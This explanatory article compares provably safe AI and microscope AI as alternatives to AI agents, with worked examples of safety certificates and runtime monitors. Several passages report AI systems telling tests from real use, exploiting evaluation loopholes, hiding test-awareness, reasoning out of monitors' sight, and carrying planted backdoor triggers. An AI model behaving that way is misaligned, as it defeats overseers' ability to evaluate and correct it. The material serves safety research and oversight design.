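# Provably safe AI and microscope AI as alternatives to agentic systems: what each requires and where they stand

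## What are provably safe AI and microscope AI, and what are they alternatives to?

Provably safe AI and microscope AI are two proposals for getting the benefits of advanced AI without trusting a system whose workings nobody understands. Provably safe AI lets a system act only where a mathematical proof bounds the harm it can do. Microscope AI never lets the system act. Instead, developers train a model to predict, and people study its internals to find out what it has learned, then make the decisions themselves. Both proposals would replace, or at least restrict, AI agents.

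### The problem with agents

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, with little human direction at each step. Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug does not tell it which files to open. The agent searches, edits, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that agents are a major focus of AI development. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of an international meeting in May 2026, lists their growing use and ability among the key changes of the past year.

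Most current agents run on a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them a little at a time until the program's outputs fit the examples. A network that translates French into English therefore holds no list of grammar rules that an engineer could open and correct. VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe the consequence in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios: the people who make AI admit that they cannot fully control it because they do not fully understand it.

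Engineers who don't understand how an AI system works internally can still test it, but they can't try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible twenty-word requests. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many to try, so testers use a sample. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what sampling misses. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A saboteur could also plant a hidden trigger that testers would have almost no chance of finding unless they already knew what it was. Even relying on good test results means assuming that future conditions will resemble the test. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, then do worse once human drivers get used to it and start driving more aggressively around it.

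Testing has also become harder as models have improved. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Another check, reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, may also be becoming less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two comparisons are weak evidence of a trend, but they come from different companies and both suggest that this check is becoming less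 effective.

An agent therefore acts on reasoning that people can't read or test exhaustively. Provably safe AI addresses the limits of testing, because a proof covers every case. Microscope AI assumes that people can learn to read a model's reasoning.

### Provably safe AI: a proof before the action

Formal verification means using a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program or system meets a specification in every case the mathematical model covers. For example, running a sorting program on a thousand lists shows only whether it works on those lists. A proof can show that, for every possible list, the output is in order and contains the same items as the input.

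Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the method is attractive for AI because a valid proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. People can therefore let a powerful machine they do not trust search for a proof, then verify the result with a checker small enough to inspect.

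Provably safe AI builds on that asymmetry. Before a system does something that could cause serious harm, there must be a proof that the harm stays within a limit people have set. A separate component, the gatekeeper, blocks any action that lacks a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that wants AI to help it make and spread a virus. Under their scheme, the DNA synthesis machine would not run without a proof of safety, the data centre's chips would not run an uncertified program, and the drones meant to disperse the virus would stay on the ground. The AI may write the code and the proof, but people keep it from controlling the proof-checker. The scheme does not depend on the AI being well behaved, because no system, however capable, can prove a false theorem, so a valid proof holds even if a hostile system wrote it.

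However, such a proof establishes a fact about a mathematical description of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues, who call their version guaranteed safe AI, build that description from a world model (how actions affect the world) and a safety specification (which effects are acceptable), and a verifier checks the system against both. If the description leaves out some way of causing harm, that harm can still happen even though the proof is valid.

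### Microscope AI: knowledge without an actor

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs. For example, a team at OpenAI under Chris Olah inspected certain image-recognition networks and found that they detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the results to recognise a dog whichever way it faces. Nobody designed this arrangement, which Evan Hubinger describes in the 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. More recently, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a tool that turns the lists of numbers inside a language model into English descriptions. They applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally registered that it was being tested but did not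 mention this in its answers.

Microscope AI uses interpretability tools to learn about the subject a model was trained on, whereas interpretability work usually aims to understand the model itself. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes two steps. First, developers train a predictive model on data that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model performs no optimisation, meaning that it does not search for ways to reach some objective. Then people use the same tools to see what the model learned about the data, and use that knowledge to guide their decisions.

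Suppose a hospital trained a network on millions of patient records to predict who recovers from an illness. Someone using it as microscope AI would mainly examine the network to learn what its predictions depend on, rather than enter a patient's details to get a forecast. They might find a combination of blood values that no doctor had thought to connect, and would then run a trial to test the finding.

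That also separates a microscope from an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Olah uses Google Translate as an example. As an oracle, it translates sentences from one language to another, and its value lies in those translations. The microscope version would be an interface to all the knowledge of language that the translator holds implicitly, which a linguist could study without asking for a translation.

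### Restricting what a system may do, or removing its ability to act

Both proposals avoid relying on an opaque agent's good behaviour, but they differ on whether there is an agent at all. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system as an AI agent and other components that together carry a quantitative safety guarantee. The agent still plans and chooses, but the proof restricts which of its choices take effect. The network inside may stay unreadable as long as the result passes verification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect something stricter. They think the powerful systems people finally deploy will mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover the algorithms, and computers would run them as conventional code with a proof attached, which could still fly a drone or run a factory.

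In Hubinger's 2020 version of microscope AI, the model predicts but does not act. People study it and use what it has learned to guide their own decisions, so there are no machine actions for a gatekeeper to check. Olah's idea, as the 2019 post describes it, is a little looser, because insights from the model might inform actions either through a human or "in some automated way". If an automated system makes the decisions, that system is an agent, and the safety of the whole depends on it.

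The two approaches therefore require people to understand different things. For a proof, they must describe the relevant part of the world, and the harm in question, mathematically before the system acts. The proof-based approach fails when the verifier accepts an action whose harm the description missed. Microscope AI needs no advance definition of harm, since people judge each decision as it comes up, but it is useless unless they can read the network. It fails when they misread the model, or when their tools miss a learned optimiser inside it. Hubinger treats it as an open question whether anyone can cleanly separate modelling from optimisation, even in theory.

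The two approaches overlap somewhat. Tegmark and Omohundro would like interpretability tools to extract the algorithms that networks have learned, so that engineers can rewrite them as code and prove things about them. Microscope AI also involves extracting what a network has learned.

### Where the two ideas came from

Provable safety has a longer history than microscope AI. George Necula's 1998 thesis introduced proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it will follow certain rules when run. Tegmark and Omohundro trace their approach to a 2013 paper by Omohundro and a 2018 lecture by Tegmark. Before they published their full proposal, *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe general AI is feasible. He argued that any such proof would rest on current physics, which may be revised, and that the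 only designs that allow a proof might need impossible amounts of computation.

The 2023 paper went much further than its predecessors and called provable safety the only path to controllable general AI. Part of its argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find that way. This reasoning is sound for a computer that the axioms describe completely. But it does not help find the proof, which might be far too long to write down, and it does not cover anything in the computer's surroundings that the axioms omit.

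A year later Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, grouped this and several related agendas under the name guaranteed safe AI. They ask for somewhat less than the 2023 paper. Where a full proof is out of reach, they accept an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing power increases. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but it doesn't account for an adversary looking for gaps in the theory.

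The idea of microscope AI began in an essay on visualising neural networks, where Olah compared the images to the view through a telescope, which teaches us something about the telescope but, more remarkably, about the stars. The proposal appeared in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah and labelled as an interpretation. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* opens with Olah's complaint that people who work on AI safety talk a great deal about avoiding a race to the bottom, yet seem to have accepted that somebody has to build agents. Olah did not think the reason for this was foolish, and agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes. But no law compels anyone to build agents, and Olah thought they looked like the default mainly because so many of the people who think about advanced AI see them as the shortest route to it.

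The post names one exception to the general acceptance, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that advanced AI could arrive as an expanding set of services, each with a bounded task, and that developing new services could itself be one of them. On this view, agents are one class of product, and progress doesn't require them. Drexler's example is again translation. A translator might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but would still only turn one text into another. Unlike the other two dissents, this one relies on limits to each system's task, information and resources, and requires neither a proof nor a readable network. Four years later, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler thought that the model had held up well in general but conceded that large language models had made general agents easier to develop than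 expected. Their development seemed likely to Drexler by then, and it has since happened.

### Three questions for both proposals

Provably safe AI requires people to understand the world the system acts on and the harm to avoid, while microscope AI requires them to understand the neural network.

A safety proof is only as certain as its assumptions. To use microscope AI, people must be confident enough in their reading of a model to act on it, and confident enough that the model contains no hidden optimiser. Teams that build interpretability tools have become more modest about how much they will be able to read. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful problems. Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic a year later.

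To judge whether an approach is competitive, Hubinger asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing its lead, and whether the finished product would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. World output in 2023 was about $105 trillion, and Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether spending $1 trillion of that, or $50 trillion, on provably safe infrastructure would be worth it for the sake of survival.

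## What would a mathematical guarantee of safety consist of?

Each guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues want for AI puts an upper limit on the probability that a particular system causes a particular harm, given a particular description of the world. The world model provides the description, the safety specification defines the harm and sets the limit, and the verifier establishes that the limit holds. A water tank is a simple example of how these parts fit together.

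### A guarantee for a water tank

Suppose the level in a tank changes by one unit every minute, rising with probability 0.4 and falling with probability 0.6. It starts at 2. The process stops safely if the level reaches 0, and the tank overflows if it reaches 10. This description is the world model. The safety specification, set by the engineers in charge, is that the chance of overflow must be below 5%.

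To prove that the tank meets the specification, the engineers can use a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find and easy to check, and whose validity implies the safety property. One that works here is a formula that gives every level x a number:

V(x) = 1.5^(x−10)

V equals 1 at the overflow level and shrinks by a third for each unit below it, so at the starting level of 2 it is about 0.039. If the water rises, V becomes 1.5 × V(x), and if the water falls, V becomes V(x) / 1.5. Its expected value after the next minute is therefore

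0.4 × 1.5 × V(x) + 0.6 × V(x) / 1.5 = 0.6 × V(x) + 0.4 × V(x) = V(x)

So the expected value of V stays at 0.039 however long the process runs. V is 1 in every run where the tank overflows and never negative in the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of an overflow. That probability is therefore at most 3.9%, and the tank passes.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises. By Ville's inequality, if a supermartingale is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. In the tank, an overflow multiplies V by 25.6, so the chance of an overflow is at most 1/25.6, or 3.9%. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) also uses Ville's inequality, for a different purpose described below.

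The exact chance of an overflow is about 2.2%. The bound is higher because V is 0.017 at level 0, where the process has stopped and the tank can no longer overflow. A better certificate, (1.5^x − 1) / (1.5^10 − 1), is 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top, and gives the exact figure. Both certificates are valid, but if the engineers had required a risk below 3%, V would not have been enough to show that the tank met the requirement. Neither certificate could show that a tank met it if the risk under the model was 3% or more.

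Suppose, however, that a valve has worn and the true chance of a rise is 0.5. The proof is still valid, because it describes a tank whose level rises with probability 0.4, but the real tank now overflows in 20% of runs, four times the limit. Every guarantee is relative to a world model, and rechecking the proof will not reveal errors in that model.

The engineers could make their model less likely to be wrong by assuming less. If they assume only that the chance of a rise is never above 0.45, they can replace 1.5 in the better certificate with 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. The new certificate holds for every tank that meets this assumption, including one where that chance changes from minute to minute. But the bound increases to 7.7%, which is too high to meet the specification, and the assumption still doesn't cover the worn valve.

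### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define the three parts for AI systems in general. A world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. It returns a set because some uncertainty has no known odds. "The level rises with probability 0.4" gives one distribution, while "the probability is at most 0.45" gives a set, and the guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set. The model must include every future effect that bears on the specification and, where it cannot be exact, should include too much rather than too little. For a self-driving car, it would contain models of the car's components, other road users and their behaviour, the road layout and the weather. Experts would write some of these models, and the rest would come from data.

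A safety specification takes the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a harm. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, gives a sample specification. It requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that anyone comes to harm with the AI in control who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Accidents that would have happened anyway therefore don't count against the AI, but it could also meet this specification while ignoring someone it could easily have saved.

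This specification concerns outcomes, so it needs a world model. A rule that a chatbot must never print a certain word concerns only the chatbot's output, and a program can check it without one. A specification also differs from the reward that developers often train AI systems to maximise, because it must be possible to satisfy completely. Once the tank's controller keeps the chance of an overflow below 5%, lowering it further does not satisfy the specification any better. The 5% limit is a choice about acceptable risk, and Dalrymple and colleagues would like society to make such choices by collective deliberation.

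The verifier computes or estimates the number defined in the specification. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within the permitted range. In the tank example, the verifier is one line of algebra. For larger systems, it could be a proof assistant such as Lean, in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof.

The paper grades the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

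| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges follow their intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people test against their own | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
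| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Random tests from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
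| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same eventual coverage, starting where trouble is likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a full proof |
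| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The levels in one column don't correspond to those in another, and one system can combine different levels. For example, its designers might hold its sensors to level 5 but accept a much weaker model of how people behave. The lowest and highest world-model levels both have no world model, level 0 because nobody has stated the assumptions and level 5 because the proof needs none.

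According to the paper, strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 would eventually cover every input, but anyone who stops one after a week can't tell how much is left to check. The tank has a level 10 verifier, since anyone can follow the algebra, but its world model is at level 3 at best, and the problem with the worn valve lies in that model. It is much harder to tell whether anyone could write an adequate model of a city street, or a definition of harm to go with it, than whether a proof about them would be valid.

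### Barrier functions and learned certificates

Control engineers used certificates long before anyone proposed them for advanced AI. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024) trace them to Lyapunov functions, which assign each state of a system a value similar to energy. If a pendulum loses energy at every point in its swing, we know without calculating its path that it must come to rest. A barrier function applies the same idea to safety by marking a boundary between the states where a system starts and the states it must avoid. The proof shows that the system never crosses this boundary.

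Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, work through an example with two quantities, x₁ and x₂, that influence each other as they change. Plotted as a point on a plane, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The barrier function is

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 and negative outside it. All the starting points lie inside the circle and the whole forbidden region lies outside. It remains to prove that, everywhere on the circle, the system's motion carries it back inside. A continuous path cannot leave the circle without crossing it, so the system never escapes. A question about infinitely many paths over unlimited time has become a question about the points on one circle.

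The tank's certificate serves the same purpose for a system with randomness. It is low where the system starts and high in the unsafe region, and its expected value doesn't rise in between. Neustroev and colleagues state that if such a certificate is at most α at the start and at least β in the unsafe region, the system avoids that region with probability at least 1 − α/β. For the tank, α is 0.039 and β is 1.

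*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) shows that, for one class of random systems over a limited time, any system that is safe with some margin has a certificate in the form of a polynomial. This doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the certificate. The best-known search method, sum-of-squares programming, works only when polynomials also describe the system itself. Neustroev and colleagues point out that this excludes systems with trigonometric functions, such as a pendulum, and systems that contain neural networks.

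Researchers have therefore begun to train a neural network to be the certificate. The network takes a state and returns a number, as V does for the tank. Training on sample states pushes the network towards meeting the conditions, but a verifier must then prove that it meets them at every state, not only at the samples. Neustroev and colleagues do this by computing guaranteed limits on the network's output over whole regions of states at once. One of their certificates covers a pendulum that a neural controller balances against random disturbances. For each starting position, the certificate gives a minimum probability that the pendulum reaches the target region without entering a forbidden one and then stays there.

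Learned certificates can also give tighter bounds. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) compares them with linear certificates and shows that the bound moves closer to the true probability as the network gains neurons. The bounds are also loose partly because of the conditions a certificate must meet. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) shows that the usual conditions are stricter than necessary in states that are already unsafe, and that relaxing them there tightens the bounds.

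It is less clear that learned certificates are easy to check. Ammann writes in the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* that they are far easier to check than to find, which is certainly true of the tank. But a trained network is only a conjecture that certain inequalities hold at infinitely many points, and proving it can take most of the computation. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which uses learned certificates to verify hardware designs, reports that checking the certificates took most of the computing time even though the networks were tiny. The method still scaled better than traditional symbolic model checking. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) identifies verification after training as the step that limits scale. The networks in control systems are also far smaller than language models, so success with a pendulum is little evidence about a certificate for a frontier model.

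### The gatekeeper workflow

In the gatekeeper workflow that Dalrymple proposes, AI models help human experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change, as programmers review each other's code. Another AI system is trained as an easy-to-verify controller, and a further one searches for a certificate that the controller meets the specification. A formally verified proof checker then accepts or rejects the certificate, and only a controller with an accepted certificate is put into use.

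In this scheme, the AI systems that help build the world model stay at roughly human ability, while the proof search and the controller may be far beyond it. This makes sense because the checker catches a false proof however capable the system that produced it, but only human reviewers can catch a misleading world model before it is used.

Cao and colleagues have built a small version of the propose-and-check loop. A language model receives a description of a system and proposes a certificate and, if needed, a controller. Their program turns the proposal into a list of conditions to prove and tests them on sample states, which quickly rules out many bad candidates. The conditions then go either to automated solvers, which search for a counterexample, or to Lean. Any counterexample or failed proof goes back to the language model, which can try again up to four times.

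In the circle example, the model's first proposal gave four conditions to prove: the controller stays within its limits, the starting points lie inside the circle, the forbidden region lies outside it, and the motion on the circle points inwards. The solvers proved the first three within seconds. The fourth contains a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time. A second AI agent then wrote a proof in Lean. Its first two attempts failed, one because it used a lemma name that does not exist. Lean accepted the third attempt.

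The full system verified 81 of 105 test problems, compared with 63 when the language model had one attempt and no feedback. Only 25 of the problems involve five or more quantities, so the systems they describe are small by industrial standards. The 81 successes required proofs of 296 conditions. The solvers settled 253 of these, and they are much larger programs than Lean's core, so not every result rests on a small trusted checker.

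The exact wording of the conditions also matters. Earlier tools verified 19 of the 51 problems they could attempt by their own standards, which sometimes ignored a small area around the resting point or accepted an approximate answer. Only 11 of those 19 passed a check against the exact conditions, while Cao and colleagues' system verified 40 of the 51.

### Monitoring the world model and switching to a backup

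Once a controller is in use, its guarantee depends on the world continuing to match the model. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. They suggest limiting how long a system may run before it is verified again, and monitoring it for signs that the model no longer fits.

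Giacobbe and colleagues have designed such a monitor for certificates like the tank's. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and updates it after every observation, so that the expected score cannot rise while the certificate's conditions hold. For the tank, it could multiply the score by 1.25 whenever the level rises and by 5/6 whenever it falls. If the chance of a rise is 0.4, the expected score stays the same, since 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. A score of 20 is therefore good evidence that the model is wrong, and it sets off the alarm.

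With the worn valve, the score tends to grow by only about 2% per minute, so the alarm takes around 150 minutes to go off. A run of this tank lasts 16 minutes on average, so by the time the alarm went off, the engineers would be on their ninth or tenth run and the tank would probably have overflowed once or twice.

The experiments show the same weakness. In a simulated building that lost 12% of its heating, the best monitor raised the alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. In a more complicated tank system with a weak fault, no monitor raised the alarm in any of the 50 runs. With a slightly stronger fault, the best monitor raised it in 34 runs, after a median of 28,507 observations. Giacobbe and colleagues leave it to future work to connect the alarm to something that makes the system safe.

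An alarm is of little use if the only response is to turn the system off. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely disable the controller of a moving car, so they want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In a design that Dalrymple describes, the verifier checks before every action that the backup could still very likely recover afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once, without waiting for statistical evidence. It can very likely recover from that point, because the ​check before the previous action established this.

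Suppose the tank's backup shuts the inlet, after which the level can only fall. At level 8 the check succeeds, because the level will be at most 9 a minute later and the backup could still prevent an overflow. At level 9 the check fails, because the level might reach 10 in the next minute, so the inlet closes. The tank never overflows, whether the chance of a rise is 0.4 or 0.5. This guarantee also depends on a world model, in which the gauge is accurate, the inlet shuts when told to, and the level never rises by more than one unit in a minute. But those assumptions are easier to inspect than a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues plan something similar for self-driving cars, where the backup would have a more modest specification and rely on weaker assumptions about the road.

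### How a guarantee differs from a test result

Developers now release a model if few enough of its sampled answers are unsafe. Dalrymple would instead require a statement that, for every starting condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe outcome is below the limit. The tank's certificate already works this way. V(5) is 0.13, so a tank that starts at 5 has at most a 13% chance of overflowing, and the same formula gives a bound for every other starting level.

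A tester has to repeat the tests for each starting level, and testing for rare harms takes many runs. Dalrymple's sample specification limits the failure rate to below 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that a system meets that limit, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Yet a test on the real system has an advantage over a proof because it does not depend on a world model. Running the tank with the worn valve twenty times would take an afternoon and produce about four overflows, which would show the engineers that something was wrong with their model. Learning from failures in this way is acceptable with a water tank, but not with a system whose first failure would be a catastrophe.

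## Can the world, and harm, be described well enough for a proof to mean anything?

The worn valve in the tank example shows that a proof can be valid for the model of a tank but not hold for the real tank. Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless argue that nothing weaker than proof will protect people from AI systems more capable than humans. If they are right, this protection requires adequate descriptions of the world and of harm, however hard these are to write.

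### The argument that only proof will do

The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will run a hostile AI system that is better than people at finding weaknesses.
2. Tests and other evidence cannot rule out a weakness that such a system would find.
3. If a safety property has no proof, there is a way to violate it.
4. A valid proof of safety holds no matter who or what produced it.

Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that provable safety is probably the only way to avoid existential risk from AI.

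They support the claim about hostile systems with two incidents. Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, and its weights (the numbers that define it) leaked within a week. An anonymous hacker turned another open-source model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. Chaos-GPT was far too weak to achieve this, but the episode strongly suggests that someone will try.

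Testing gives real but limited confidence about ordinary malfunctions. Enough runs without a failure are good evidence of a low failure rate, as long as no attacker chooses the inputs and the system doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Tegmark and Omohundro write that absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence, which is right for hostile systems but too strong in general.

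Tegmark and Omohundro add that an adversary can't fake a theorem the way it can fake evidence. But people need evidence to build the world model, so a hostile system that can falsify sensor readings or experimental results can plant an error in it. A valid proof from that model will then mislead everyone who relies on it. Tegmark and Omohundro partly anticipate this, since their list of open problems includes provably accurate sensors.

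The link between a missing proof and a real weakness comes from Gödel's completeness theorem, and it holds for a finite computer that the axioms fully describe. Theoretical limits on certifying AI safety still allow proofs about particular systems. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably, where "completely" means that it approves every safe system. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, answers an earlier argument of this type. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides a given property for every possible program, but engineers only need proofs about the programs they choose to write. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. A gatekeeper can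 give up completeness. It will then block some safe systems because nobody has found a proof for them, which makes it less useful but doesn't reduce safety.

A theorem holds no matter who proves it, but only for a model of the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their values. A proof that assumes memory stores data perfectly cannot rule out such an attack.

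Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion goes too far. The premises support the claim that only a proof can guarantee safety, which is close to true by definition, but they don't show that anything short of a guarantee will end in disaster. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from the same year, Tegmark (2023) set the standard that harm must be impossible under the laws of physics. Guaranteed safe AI already has a weaker standard, since it allows bounds on probability. Some people who are at least as worried about advanced AI don't want to wait for a proof at all. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea because a proof might not govern what an AI actually does if we are wrong about how the world works.

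The argument is therefore strongest where an adversary can choose the inputs and people can describe the system accurately. The main dispute is over how much of the world fits that description.

### Proofs about models and facts about the world

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses this example to show how little such proofs cover. The guarantee applied to bugs in the program, but not to the descent itself or even to a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

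Dickson expects the gap to be much wider for living things. Proving that a new virus was harmless would require predicting its effect on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The modeller would also need to know the body's initial state. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) writes in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that DNA safety proofs would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds does not oppose formal verification, and maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use.

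A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that it criticises a harder task than the one proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues list a narrower goal, DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This would require no model of the human body, only a list of forbidden sequences and a proof that the machine never makes anything on it, which is close to ordinary software verification. Yet the same researchers also make the broad proposals that Dickson criticises. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to produce only biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans, and one of Dalrymple and colleagues' worked examples would reject any sequence that could help someone make a substance harmful to health. The narrow guarantee is feasible because it doesn't cover viruses that nobody has seen before. Engineers could extend the list to everything that resembles a known pathogen, but that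 would block a good deal of vaccine research and could still miss a design that resembles nothing on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues' more general answer to complexity is to model it conservatively, by allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. Suppose a self-driving car needs two seconds to stop, and its model assumes only that pedestrians never move faster than 8 metres a second, about sprinting speed. Anyone within 16 metres of the car's path could then get in front of it before it stops. A proof based on this assumption needs no model of psychology and would be very hard to fault, but the car could never get up to speed on a street with people on the pavement. If the engineers lower the assumed limit to 2 metres a second, the distance falls to 4 metres and the car becomes usable, but the proof no longer covers a child who runs into the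 road.

They also reply that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the defender's model has to cover every plan that might. The attacker's knowledge may also be in a neural network that nobody can read, so people may still have no model they can audit.

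Proponents of provably safe AI have a stronger argument when they say that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds replies that someone must still show that the model matches reality, and would rather see researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why. But when an assumption is explicit, outsiders can dispute it and monitors can watch for signs that it has failed. That makes the proof a useful part of a safety case, though the whole case is no more certain than its weakest assumption.

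The gap between model and reality is smallest for things that people design. A chip is built to match a description its designer has already written, whereas a biologist has to work out how a cell behaves. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a fixed time. Dickson asks how buyers could know that the machine they receive matches the one in the proof, with no back door or manufacturing defect. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to inspect the system. Ammann accepts that this problem is unsolved. Cryptography and supply-chain security offer partial methods, but nobody has yet adapted them to the task.

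Dickson also predicted that AI would help much more with proofs than with models and specifications. Ammann, who directs the British programme on guaranteed safe AI, now describes a similar imbalance. As AI takes over the proof search, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which they still have to check carefully themselves.

### Learning a world model that a verifier can use

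Nobody can write down everything that might happen in a busy warehouse, so a robot there would have to learn its world model from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (Delgrange, 2026) describes how a verifier might use such a model. The robot learns a simplified description of the warehouse and an estimate of how inaccurate that description may be, and the verifier uses both. Suppose the robot has trained mainly in the central corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified and keep the robot out until it has more data.

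The allowance for error in the learned model can make up most of the final risk bound. Suppose a verifier proves that, in the model, the risk of a collision on a 200-step trip is at most 0.1%. If the model's probabilities may be off by 0.01 percentage points at each step, the errors can add up to 2 percentage points over the trip, which raises the bound for the real warehouse to 2.1%. Confirming such a small error would take roughly 30,000 observations of each kind of situation, so much of the testing that the proof was meant to replace would still be needed to collect data. The same observations can still support proofs about many controllers, as long as those controllers stay in situations that the data cover.

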